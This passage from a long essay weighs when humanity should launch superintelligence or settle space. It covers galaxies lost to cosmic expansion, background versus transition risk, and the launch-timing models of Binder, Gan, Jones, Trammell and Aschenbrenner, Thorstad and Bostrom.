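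This would cut humanity's possible share far below 20 billion galaxies, even if nobody waited. It would also increase the loss from waiting, since rivals keep advancing in the meantime. Hanson and colleagues don't calculate this loss, but their meeting times allow a rough estimate. If humans and their neighbours expand at the same speed and stop where they meet, starting a year late gives the neighbours an extra year to advance, and the two sides split the remaining gap. Humans then lose half a year's travel in every direction. If the two sides would otherwise have met after T years, the distance humans reach falls by a fraction of 1/(2T) and the volume by about 3/(2T).

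| Delay | Lost to cosmic expansion alone | Lost if rivals are 2 billion years away | Lost if rivals are 200 million years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 2 in 100 million | 8 in 100 million | 8 in 10 million |
| 10,000 years | 2 in a million | 8 in a million | 8 in 100,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 0.08% | 0.8% |

(The last two columns give shares of the smaller region that humans could have claimed by leaving at once, and times to a meeting assume an immediate start.)

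The estimate is probably too high, because it places rivals at the nearest distance on every side. Even this estimate puts the loss from a delay of centuries at less than one part in 100,000. A million-year delay could lose much more. In one of the scenarios that Hanson and colleagues simulated, there is a 1% chance of a meeting within six million years, in which case the delay would lose about a quarter of the region.

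Much of this rests on slim evidence, mainly when humans appeared and the absence of visible aliens. The puzzle of our early arrival mostly disappears if advanced life takes few hard steps to evolve and planets around small, long-lived stars are uninhabitable. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) raises the possibility that machines can spread without changing how galaxies look. If so, an apparently empty sky is weaker evidence that nobody is expanding, and rivals could be nearer or slower than the model implies.

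Whether galaxies that go to somebody else are lost is also a moral question. On the total view, a galaxy full of flourishing aliens is as good as one full of flourishing humans, so the loss is serious only if the rivals would use the galaxy badly or leave it empty.

Armstrong and Sandberg describe how even a peaceful civilisation, happy to leave the universe alone, could expand for fear that rivals would do so first. Since launching probes takes few resources, expanding first is the safest course. They suggest that such a civilisation could send probes to guard distant galaxies without using them. Filling the universe with self-copying guards would itself be a radical and irreversible step, though a supporter of deferral may see it as a way to keep options open. The guards would also have to follow instructions written before the reflection had finished. Judging by the table, aliens are little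 reason for such haste. Rivalry between human groups is more urgent, because those groups could act within years.

### Does an early start compound?

Another objection is that settlement is like investment. The first settlers build factories and laboratories, which produce more settlers and better probes, so starting late might lose much more than the time spent waiting.

Compound growth makes an early start look valuable only while the growth lasts. Suppose an economy doubles every year for a century, until it uses everything within reach, and then stays at that size for ten billion years. If it starts a year late, it is half as large as it would have been throughout the century of growth, but the gap disappears once it reaches full size. Over the whole period, it loses the equivalent of one year at full size, or one part in ten billion.

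Growth in space must also slow eventually, because compound growth is exponential but the volume that settlers can reach grows at most with the cube of time. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, probes fly directly to their targets from one or a few starting points, so people don't need to settle a hundred star systems before sending probes to distant galaxies. Resources from nearby stars could still speed up research into faster probes, which is a reasonable argument against waiting many thousands of years to settle them. The argument is weaker against a delay of a century, because in that time even light could make a round trip only to stars within 50 light years.

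Starting early gives a lasting advantage if rivals can take what a latecomer leaves. The compounding argument therefore depends on rivals, and if those rivals are aliens, the loss from waiting is roughly what the table shows.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Some physicists and philosophers have considered whether waiting could make the universe's resources more valuable. Sandberg and colleagues begin with Landauer's limit, the physical principle that erasing one bit of information uses at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat and k is Boltzmann's constant. Even an ideal computer has to erase some bits to correct its errors. The coldest widely available natural heat sink is the radiation left over from the Big Bang, now about 3 degrees above absolute zero. As space expands, this radiation will keep cooling for about 1.4 trillion years, until it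 reaches a floor near 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees. The same energy could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits.

They proposed this as a possible reason why we see no aliens. Advanced civilisations might be aestivating, or sleeping through a hot season. If the idea is right, Bostrom's idle computers are hardly a loss, because a civilisation that wanted as much computation as possible would leave them switched off for now anyway. However, the idea doesn't support leaving space alone, because such a civilisation would still expand early, take control of raw materials and then save them.

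Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that the physics is mistaken. Erasing a bit means moving disorder out of the computer's memory and into something else. Sandberg and colleagues assumed the disorder had to go into the background radiation, which takes less energy when the radiation is colder. But today's universe is full of matter not yet in equilibrium, such as hot objects near cold ones, and this matter can absorb the disorder. An engine running between a hot object and a cold one can clear the memory until their temperatures are equal. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far from equilibrium the objects were at the start, and waiting for the background to cool doesn't increase it.

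Bennett and colleagues argue that a civilisation gains by waiting only after it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every temperature difference it can exploit. Until then, the falling temperature is an extra reason to take control of more matter. A civilisation could even use cold, inert material to build a container, trap some of today's relatively warm radiation inside and later run an engine on the difference in temperature. Bennett and colleagues admit that their model simplifies the cosmology, and Ord adds that hardware that works at such low temperatures may be impossible to build. Their objection still removes the main reason for thinking that a civilisation should leave its computers idle today.

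The dispute makes little difference to how much people would lose by waiting a century. If computation in a colder universe really took 10³⁰ times less energy, every galaxy would be more valuable by that factor, whether people lost it by waiting or through extinction. The share that moves out of reach in a century would still be 2 parts in 100 million.

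## How much risk must a delay remove to be worth it?

If the only loss from waiting were the galaxies that drift out of reach, then on the total view a century's delay would be worthwhile whenever it cut existential risk by more than 2 parts in 100 million. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

He gave the reason, that galaxies last for billions of years, but not the calculation, which is easy to reconstruct. If people could use the universe's resources for about a billion years, each year of delay would lose about a billionth of the value. Reducing risk by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of up to 0.01 × 1 billion, or 10 million, years. Ord's rate of loss, one part in five billion per year, gives 50 million years.

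Both numbers leave out the wars, plagues and asteroids that humanity would still face during the delay. Ten million years is more than 30 times as long as our species has existed. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural disasters have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year. If the chance were exactly 1 in 870,000, humanity would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of surviving a 10-million-year wait.

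So Bostrom's percentage point must be the reduction in risk left after subtracting any danger people face during the delay. He was describing how much delay that reduction would be worth, not recommending a wait that long, and he expected that people could realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades.

### Background risk and transition risk

Background risk accumulates with every year spent waiting, as the risk of nuclear war does while nuclear weapons exist. Transition risk comes once, from taking a step such as launching superintelligence. Bostrom called these state risk and step risk.

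A family living below a cracked dam faces danger whether they stay or leave. The dam might burst any night, and the only way out is an icy mountain road. Waiting for the ice to melt makes the drive safer but adds more nights under the dam, so the right day to leave depends on how fast the ice is melting and how bad the crack is.

During a delay, even a low background risk of disaster causes a far greater expected loss than cosmic expansion does. At 0.1% a year, humanity has a 9.5% chance of disaster over a century, which is about five million times the share of galaxies lost to expansion in that time. At that rate, reducing transition risk by one percentage point justifies only about ten years of waiting, and at 1% a year it justifies only one. If natural disasters were the only danger, the same reduction would justify about 8,700 years, even using the upper limit for their risk.

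Nobody knows the true background risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's risk at about 0.1% a year to match a widely cited figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change. Excluding AI, Ord's estimates come to roughly 7% a century, or 0.07% a year. A risk of 1% a year would amount to 63% over a century, nearly four times Ord's total for all causes.

### The best date to take the step

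Damon Binder built a simple model of this choice in 2021. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) lists it among earlier work on when to launch. Binder assumed that humanity can launch superintelligence whenever it likes. A launch that goes well ends all danger and lets humanity achieve its full potential, while one that goes badly kills everyone. The only aim is to make the good outcome as likely as possible.

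Let m be the background risk per year and p(t) the transition risk if the launch happens after t years. Humanity has to survive the wait and then the launch, so its chance of coming through is

S(t) = e^(−mt) × (1 − p(t)).

One more year of waiting lowers the transition risk by −p′(t), the rate at which p is falling. It also adds a chance m of disaster before the launch, but this makes a difference only where the launch would have gone well, which has probability 1 − p(t). People should therefore keep waiting while −p′(t) is larger than m(1 − p(t)), and launch when the two are equal:

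−p′(t) = m(1 − p(t)).

Suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of ending in disaster, and safety research cuts that risk by about a tenth each year, so that p(t) = 0.2e^(−0.1t). Then −p′(t) = 0.1p(t), and the condition becomes p = m/(m + 0.1).

- *Background risk of 0.1% a year.* People should launch once the transition risk has fallen to about 1%, which takes 30 years. Their chance of coming through is 96%, compared with 80% if they launch at once.
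- *Background risk of 1% a year.* They should launch at a transition risk of about 9%, after 8 years. Their chance of coming through is 84%.

People can also wait too long. With a background risk of 1%, any delay longer than about 19 years is worse than launching immediately. With a risk of 0.1%, the limit is about 223 years.

The loss of galaxies adds only 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ to m. In the example with a background risk of 0.1%, it brings the best launch date forward by about a minute. On the total view, danger on Earth almost entirely determines how long people should wait.

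Binder noticed that rival governments may launch AI sooner than is best for humanity. A government that fears losing a nuclear war cares about its own survival, so its m may be close to 1% when humanity's is 0.1%. It would then launch its AI at a transition risk of 9%, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk fell to 1%. A safety technique that cut the risk to 8% could even do harm if it led such a government to launch when it would otherwise have waited until the risk was much lower.

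The best date also depends on how quickly waiting makes the step safer. The table gives the best wait for several rates of improvement, all starting from the same 20% risk.

| Background risk per year | Transition risk falls 10% a year | Falls 1% a year | Falls 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 years | launch at once | launch at once |
| 0.1% | 30 years | 79 years | launch at once |
| 0.01% | 53 years | 300 years | 790 years |
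| 1 in 870,000 (natural disasters at most) | 98 years | 750 years | 5,200 years |
| 1 in 5 billion (loss of galaxies only) | 184 years | 1,600 years | 14,000 years |

Slow improvement in safety is a reason to wait longer only when the background risk is very low. Otherwise it is a reason not to wait at all, because each year of waiting would expose people to danger for almost no benefit. If safety improves quickly, even people who face no danger on Earth should go ahead in under two centuries. The 50 million years in the earlier calculation is the longest delay they should accept to remove one percentage point of risk, and they would never need to wait that long.

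The delayed step can also come after the launch of superintelligence. Under the deferral strategy, a society might already have superintelligence, use it only for familiar outcomes, and postpone something like sending probes to other stars. It has already taken the risk of launching, so we can read p(t) as the chance that the postponed choice turns out permanently bad, which also counts as an existential catastrophe. If moral understanding improves very slowly, a reflection lasting thousands of years is the best plan in the bottom two rows of the table and a mistake in the top two. This supports Ord's view that humanity should reach existential security before it starts the long reflection.

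It also gives deferral an advantage over simply stopping. The gains people would take first include better vaccines and early warning of pandemics, which should lower m. In the example, cutting the background risk from 1% to 0.1% a year extends the best wait from 8 years to 30 and raises the chance of surviving from 84% to 96%. But the AI systems that produce those gains may be dangerous to operate, which would also add to m.

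### How productive is the extra time?

Binder's calculation requires knowing how fast the transition risk will fall. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) studies what a regulator can promise without knowing this. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leading AI company that divides its computing power among serving customers, building stronger models and doing safety research. Operating a capable model carries some risk each month, and training a stronger one carries more. Safety research reduces both risks, at a rate nobody has measured.

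The numbers come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, which has proposed ways to slow AI development. At full speed, the company developing the AI takes 18 months to get from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work. The chance that people irreversibly lose control along the way is 75%.

Suppose a regulator wants to keep the monthly risk near 1% and finish no more than 12 months late, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up. Without new safety knowledge, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the monthly limit, so researchers would have to halve it nearly six times. This would take at least 17 of the 30 months available, even if the company devoted all its computing power to safety. Even ignoring the work of building the model in the same 30 months, the regulator can't meet both goals if safety research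 is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

Under Gan's main policy, the company first stops to do only safety research, then follows its original development path. Its computing power quadruples each year in this scenario, so if it starts a year late, it can follow the same path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half and use the rest for safety. At the lowest productivity for which this policy keeps both promises, the chance of catastrophe is 8% rather than 75%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years.

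If these figures are right, the delay is easily worth it in Binder's terms. The chance of coming through rises from 25% to 92%, so a year's wait would be a mistake only if other dangers had more than a 73% chance of ending civilisation in that year. But the size of the benefit depends on a 75% risk that forecasters estimated by judgement rather than measurement, and on the assumption that what researchers learn about today's models protects people from much stronger ones. If that knowledge doesn't carry over, a year's wait might achieve very little.

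### What the economists' models add

Binder counted only survival, but economists also count what AI would add to ordinary life, so they can use their models to estimate how much extinction risk the familiar gains would justify.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), a working paper later titled *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), begins with an AI that raises incomes by 10% but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year people use it. Average consumption in the United States is about $40,000 a year, and people there value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times as much. Losing 1% of a year's life is therefore like losing 6% of income. That is less than the 10% gain, so people should start using the AI. As they get richer, they value a year of life more highly compared with extra income, and at some point they should stop.

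How soon people should stop using the AI depends mostly on how quickly extra money loses its value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to welfare, they should use it for 40 years, which raises incomes 55-fold and carries a total extinction risk of one in three. Economists often assume that welfare approaches a ceiling as income grows. Under one standard version, people should stop after four and a half years, with incomes 57% higher and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they shouldn't start under either assumption, since 2% of a year's life is worth 12% of income.

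In Jones's second model, adopting the AI carries a one-time risk of extinction, but incomes grow faster if humanity survives. He also considers the possibility that the AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the highest one-time risk worth taking.

| How welfare responds to income | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited income at once | Unlimited income, death rate halved |
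|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no ceiling | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Ceiling | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Ceiling, reached faster | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If there is a limit to how much wealth can improve people's lives, even unlimited wealth justifies little extinction risk, but longer lives justify a lot. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both change how long people can expect to live. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also finds that the tolerable risk is much lower for more risk-averse societies and rises with the growth AI brings.

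On the total view, the relevant case in Jones's model is the one with almost no discounting of the future. In that case, the acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI brings only wealth, but rises above 90% if AI also halves the death rate. It rises so far because all later generations would live longer too and, since Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, the population would grow faster for ever. In a simpler example where the number of births each year stays constant, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the population, so the acceptable risk of extinction on the total view would be 50%.

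This is a weaker argument for speed than it looks, because Jones compares adopting the AI with never adopting it, while the deferral strategy would adopt it later. Suppose the risk is 50% today and ten years of research would reduce it to 40%. Adopting the AI now may be better than never adopting it, but waiting would raise the chance of the long-lived future from 50% to 60%, and the ten years lost would be a small fraction of that future. Jones himself says that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further, and only then use calculations like his. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include the option of pausing to improve safety. In August 2025 he reported that the original code contained an error, and that the corrected code makes a pause the best choice in some cases where it had not been before.

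Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a more direct case for speed. In their simplest model, the yearly risk depends on the level of technology, so they calculate the total risk by multiplying the yearly risk at each level by the time society spends there and adding up the results. Moving through every level twice as fast halves the total. If society stops for good at a level with any risk, it will eventually be destroyed, however low the yearly risk is. They imagine a disaster that sends the world back to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

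Going faster helps only if more advanced technology eventually becomes safe, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason why it might. People in a rich society gain little from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should be willing to spend more on safety. The yearly risk would then follow what economists call a Kuznets curve, rising at first and later falling, as pollution has been thought to do when countries grow richer. The risk would fall fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely only if welfare has a ceiling of the kind Jones considered.

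In one simulation, the yearly risk is 0.1% today and peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity has a 65% chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Halting all technological progress for a decade would lower it by about the same amount, so on these figures a general halt would have to remove at least that much risk to be worthwhile. If launching superintelligence carries a risk of around 10% or 20%, the halt would need to remove only a small fraction of it.

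In the model, speed reduces risk when danger comes from staying at a risky level of technology. When danger comes from the act of introducing a technology, the effect of speed is ambiguous. If each invention is a separate gamble with fixed odds, taking all the gambles sooner leaves the total risk unchanged. The main result covers only an acceleration of all technologies together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that promoting vaccines while discouraging tools for making pathogens may do more good than speeding up or slowing down everything. Deferral is meant to be selective in this way. In a later version (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), they conclude that the rate of technological growth with the lowest risk is typically above zero and could easily be high. That counts against a long general halt but has little bearing on postponing particular steps.

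A contributor to the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggested that people might be able to lower the peak of the curve without giving up growth, by spending a larger share of their resources on safety. Whether they would do so is partly a political question. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that somebody chooses safety policy well, even if that person cares little about the distant future, and they say that speed can increase risk when policy fails badly enough.

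### What if the danger never ends?

Bostrom's figure of 10 million years and Binder's model both rest on the assumption that the future will be almost entirely safe after a successful transition. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad asks how the value of reducing risk changes if danger continues century after century.

He starts with a model in which each century of human existence has the same value v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries of life at today's level. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

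Suppose people reduce this century's risk from 20% to 18% but can't change the risk in later centuries. In this model, removing that tenth of the risk is worth a tenth of a century, or ten years of life at today's level. By Bostrom's calculation, the same two percentage points would be worth 20 million years. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one extra century, because people would face the same 20% risk in the next one.

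Assuming that the future gets better over time makes reducing risk more valuable, but not by enough. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the same reduction is worth four and a half centuries. If the risk were only 0.2% per century, removing a tenth of it would be worth almost 50,000 centuries. Thorstad points out that this is odd for people who prioritize reducing the risk because they think it is severe. The higher they expect the risk to remain, the less it is worth to lower it for one century.

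Their best reply is that the risk may fall permanently. The astronomer Carl Sagan described the present as a time of perils that some civilisations survive. Thorstad calculates that if the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% after that, reducing this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the reduction is worth 27 centuries. If it lasts fifty, the value falls back to about ten years, since humanity would almost certainly die out before reaching safety.

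Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown that the danger will be brief and that lasting safety will follow. He finds appeals to growing human wisdom too vague to support a thousandfold or greater fall in risk. He also criticised an early version of Aschenbrenner's model for treating consumption as the source of risk, when the people who worry most about extinction blame new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their current model avoids this problem, and in it better technology does raise the risk directly. Thorstad's other objection, that real societies may spend far less on safety than is optimal in the model, still applies. Every country benefits when one pays for global safety, so each has a reason to leave the expense to others.

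However, Thorstad explicitly sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the danger, for example by putting a single body able to manage existential risks in control of civilisation. Binder assumed that a successful launch would end the danger. Anyone who agrees with Binder can accept Thorstad's arithmetic and still think that a small increase in the odds of success is worth a very long wait.

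Continuing danger doesn't by itself favour haste, because it lowers the value of the future whether people wait or not. But with less at stake in the future, people can no longer ignore ordinary losses during the delay. If the future is worth only four centuries of life at today's level, ten years of such life is one-fortieth of everything at stake. One suggested way to end the danger is to settle other stars, so that no single disaster could kill everyone. Deferral would postpone that too, so a society that chose to wait would need another way to make itself safe.

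## What does delay cost people now alive?

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, a toll Bostrom stresses in his 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence. On the total view, these deaths barely affect how long humanity should wait before a dangerous step, but on a person-affecting view they make up most of the loss from delay. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that a utilitarian who holds a person-affecting view must balance speed against safety. People alive today can miss a better future by dying before it arrives or by dying in a disaster caused by haste.

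Extinction would kill about eight billion people, so each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths, roughly as many as now occur in 15 months. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all of those ordinary deaths, someone who counts only existing people should accept a delay of up to about 15 months to remove one percentage point of risk. Bostrom estimated that, on the total view, the same reduction would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

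### Launch now or never

In the first model of the 2026 paper, people either launch superintelligence at once or never launch it. Bostrom assumes that without it the average person has 40 years left, roughly the gap between global life expectancy and the median age. With it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. When the yearly risk is constant, average remaining life in years is 1 divided by that risk, so a risk of 0.07% gives about 1,400 years.

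Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below 97%. The general condition also allows for a change in the quality of life:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after it. If life afterwards is twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average life, perhaps because ageing proves hard to treat, the limit falls to 33%, or to 67% if life is also twice as good.

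Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because a player who declines that game is safe. But a heart patient can often wait for a better surgeon. The 97% figure leaves out the option of waiting, so it can't be used to judge whether a launch in ten years would be better than one today.

### How long to wait for a safer launch

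The second model includes the option of waiting. If people launch after t years, when the chance of catastrophe is p(t), their expected remaining years are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t))/m₁.

The first term is the life they can expect before the launch. The second is the long life afterwards, multiplied by the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch. E(t) is highest when

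−p′(t) = m₀(1 − p(t)) − m₁.

This is Binder's condition with two changes. First, m₀ is a person's own yearly risk of death, which Bostrom sets at 1/40, or 2.5%, whereas Binder's m was the much smaller risk that a disaster destroys humanity. Second, the added term m₁ accounts for the value of living through the year of waiting, which is worth 1/1,400 of a life after launch.

The table gives some of his results for different starting risks and rates of safety progress.

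| Risk falls each year by | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today | 99% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | 58 years |
| 1% | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | 14 years | 36 years |
| 10% | launch at once | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
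| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |

Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is high and safety improves at a moderate pace. If safety improves very quickly, the work is soon done, and if it improves very slowly, waiting achieves too little to justify the delay, as in Binder's model. The formula favours an immediate launch at any risk below 69% if the risk falls by 1% a year, and at any risk below 19% if it falls by 10% a year.

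If a 20% risk falls by about a tenth each year and the background risk is 0.1%, the total view justifies waiting 30 years. Counting only people now alive, Bostrom calculates a justified wait of eight months.

However, his mortality rate exaggerates how many people a short delay would kill. A constant 2.5% a year gives the right average lifespan, but it implies about 200 million deaths next year, more than three times the actual 62 million. Most people's risk is low now and much higher in old age, so most of the deaths come late in the 40 years. The best launch date depends on how many people are dying around that date. At the actual rate of about 0.75% a year, the same formula gives a wait of about 11 years for the 20% risk, or slightly less because today's population would grow older in the meantime. That is much longer than eight months, though still much shorter than 30 years.

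### Impatience, better lives and fear of loss

Bostrom then discounts future years of life by 3% a year. Most of the 1,400 years now count for little, while dying soon is nearly as bad as before, so the best plan is to wait longer. If the risk starts at 20% and falls 10% a year, the best wait rises from 8 months to 2.6 years. If it starts at 50% and falls 1% a year, the best plan changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

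Discounting instead favors launching sooner if life after launch is much better than life now, because impatient people want the better life to start soon. With a 3% discount and life twice as good, the 20% risk is worth taking at once. But even an enormous improvement in quality doesn't justify immediate launch in every case. When the improvement is large enough, nearly all that matters is the chance of living to enjoy it, and waiting for safety to improve can sometimes raise that chance.

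Most people would also refuse a coin toss that either doubles the rest of their life or kills them. Bostrom models this by making the value of remaining life proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics. Doubling someone's remaining years then makes them only 1.67 times as valuable, so the coin toss is a bad bet. With the 3% discount and the doubled quality still in place, this raises the wait for the 20% risk from zero to 1.1 years. For a 50% risk, the wait rises from 6.7 years to 8.4, by which time the risk has fallen to about 21%.

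These changes are small, but they rest on an estimate from people's choices about lives of ordinary length. Nobody knows whether 0.74 also describes how people would value a chance of living to 1,000. Someone who thinks a few good centuries of life are nearly as good as fourteen should be much more cautious.

### A pause just before the launch

Safety research may go faster once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then study it directly under controlled conditions and even use it to help with the work. Until then, they have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for five more years and 2% from then on. A 20% risk would fall to 14% in under four months, to about 10% after 1.3 years and to only 8% after 6.3 years.

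With these rates, Bostrom's best pause is 1.3 years for a starting risk of 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for one of 80%. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If people could also choose how fast to develop the system, hurrying would be best in many of his cases. For example, if the system is ten years away and the risk is 50%, falling 5% a year until then, the best launch date is 8.7 years earlier than otherwise, because people skip the ten-year wait and then pause for 1.3 years.

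Pauses of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years recur throughout his tables, and these are the points at which he assumes safety research slows down. The pause lengths therefore depend heavily on a guess about how research will go. Someone who expects the fast period to last a decade would get a much longer pause.

Bostrom also models a pause in which people test the system without knowing at the start how dangerous it is. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, good test results bring the average launch forward by about two years, with slightly more risk. In both cases people do better than with any fixed delay. The same reasoning favours ending a deferral when specified evidence comes in, rather than after a fixed period such as the 200 years of Goertzel's guardian machine.

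### Whose deaths count for most?

People who are close to death have reason to want an earlier launch than people who are not, and an average doesn't show this conflict. If safety improves by 10% a year, Bostrom's undiscounted formula favours an immediate launch at any launch risk below 48% for someone whose risk of death is 10% a year. For someone whose risk of death stayed at 0.25% a year, it favours waiting until the launch risk falls below 2%. If the launch risk starts at 20%, the first person would launch today and the second in 24 years, even though they agree about all the facts.

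Many moral philosophers think that a benefit matters more when it goes to somebody who is badly off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick can't wait for better odds of a good outcome, and people whose lives are going badly have less to lose. People in poor countries also have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

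The argument depends on what makes a person badly off. The old have the strongest claim if what matters is how few years a person has left, but the young do if it is how few years they have lived, and delay serves the young better. Bostrom rejects this second measure with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a condition that will kill them at 30, and there is only one dose of a drug that would let either live to 50. It seems wrong to say the child has the stronger claim merely because she has lived fewer years. He prefers to compare the total length of people's lives, which gives the two equal claims. He thinks that in rich countries this measure also favours an earlier launch, because today's children can already expect longer lives than today's old people.

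Another possibility is that a life is complete at around 70, so that dying earlier is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. On this view the best launch date is much later, because the young could lose the ordinary lifespan they are likely to get, and the 1,400 years they could gain are mostly worthless. Bostrom suspects that people find the view attractive because old age now brings pain, illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of their last year in return for excellent health. The study shows that very old people in poor health want to go on living, but not whether they would want another thousand years.

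### What changes if medicine comes first

Deferral puts cures first. If those cures lower the death rate before anyone takes the dangerous step, fewer people die while waiting for it, so a longer wait makes sense.

Bostrom accepts this and gives an example. Suppose people became confident that medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. They might then prefer to launch superintelligence in 50 years, when the risk could be very low. During the wait, they would face five years of today's mortality and 45 years at about a tenth of it, equivalent to 9.5 years at present rates. On his figure of 2.5% a year, about 21% of today's population would die during the wait, compared with 71% if medicine stood still. Even before the treatments exist, people who see them coming can expect to live longer and so can be more patient.

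He doubts this will happen quickly. New treatments have to pass long clinical trials and then reach billions of people, and most deaths now come from age-related and other medical conditions, which better government or cheaper goods would do little to prevent. He thinks that if the death rate changes sharply around the time superintelligence becomes possible, it is more likely to rise than fall, for example because weaker AI systems help people make biological weapons or set off a war. How much AI short of superintelligence could improve medicine is a separate question that matters a great deal here.

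Bostrom also calculates what would happen if mortality fell to 1 in 1,400 a year as soon as the system existed, before anyone launched it. The table compares this case with his others, using the scenario above in which safety research starts fast and then slows. In every row, he assumes that life after launch is twice as good and that people are moderately averse to risk.

| Yearly risk of death during the pause | Discount rate | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
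|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 (doubled) | 3% | 3 months | 7 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 1 in 40 (unchanged) | 3% | 4 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 1 in 1,400 | 3% | 5 months | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 18 years |
| 1 in 1,400 | 1.5% | 1.3 years | 5.1 years | 15 years | 34 years |

At a 3% discount rate, almost abolishing death doesn't change how long to wait when the risk is 20%. Bostrom says the effect is not dramatic overall, for two reasons. First, most of the safety progress in this scenario comes in the first 1.3 years, so waiting longer adds little. Second, once mortality is very low, the 3% discount is a much stronger reason to hurry than the danger of dying.

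Bostrom's formulas let us separate these reasons. The next table again assumes a 20% risk that falls by a steady 10% a year. The first column, except for its second row, comes from his tables. The other entries apply his formulas to lower death rates.

| | Risk of death 2.5% a year | Risk of death 0.25% a year | Risk of death 0.07% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount, life no better after launch | 8 months | 24 years | never launch |
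| No discount, life twice as good | 6 months | 22 years | 39 years |
| 3% discount, life no better | 2.6 years | 26 years | never launch |
| 3% discount, life twice as good | launch at once | 4.5 years | 5.4 years |

For people who don't discount their future, a tenfold fall in mortality extends the best wait before launch from 8 months to about 24 years. By then the launch risk is below 2%, and only about 6% of the people alive at the start have died. Someone alive at the start has a 93% chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, compared with 80% if the launch happens immediately. At the model's rate for today's mortality, 45% of them would die during a wait of the same length.

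The 3% discount weakens this only when people also expect a better life after the launch. By itself, it lengthens the wait slightly. Combined with a doubling of quality, it cuts the wait at the lower death rate from 22 years to 4.5, because the better life loses about half its present value for every 24 years of delay. The "never" entries come from the opposite assumption, that medicine has already done everything for people that superintelligence could do, so they have no selfish reason to take any risk.

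Once medicine lowers the death rate to 0.25%, the best wait for existing people is 24 years, close to the 30 years that was best under the total view. Someone unsure which moral view is right would then no longer have to choose between very different dates. This seems to be the main way medicine strengthens the case for deferral, but it requires the treatments to reach most of the world, since a 24-year wait is still deadly for people who never get them.

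It also makes the drug that stops ageing the most important borderline case. If deferral's supporters postpone the drug, mortality stays fairly close to its present level and people who are old now lose almost everything they had to gain. If they allow it, they are mostly postponing things such as redesigned minds and space settlements, and few people now alive will die for lack of those.

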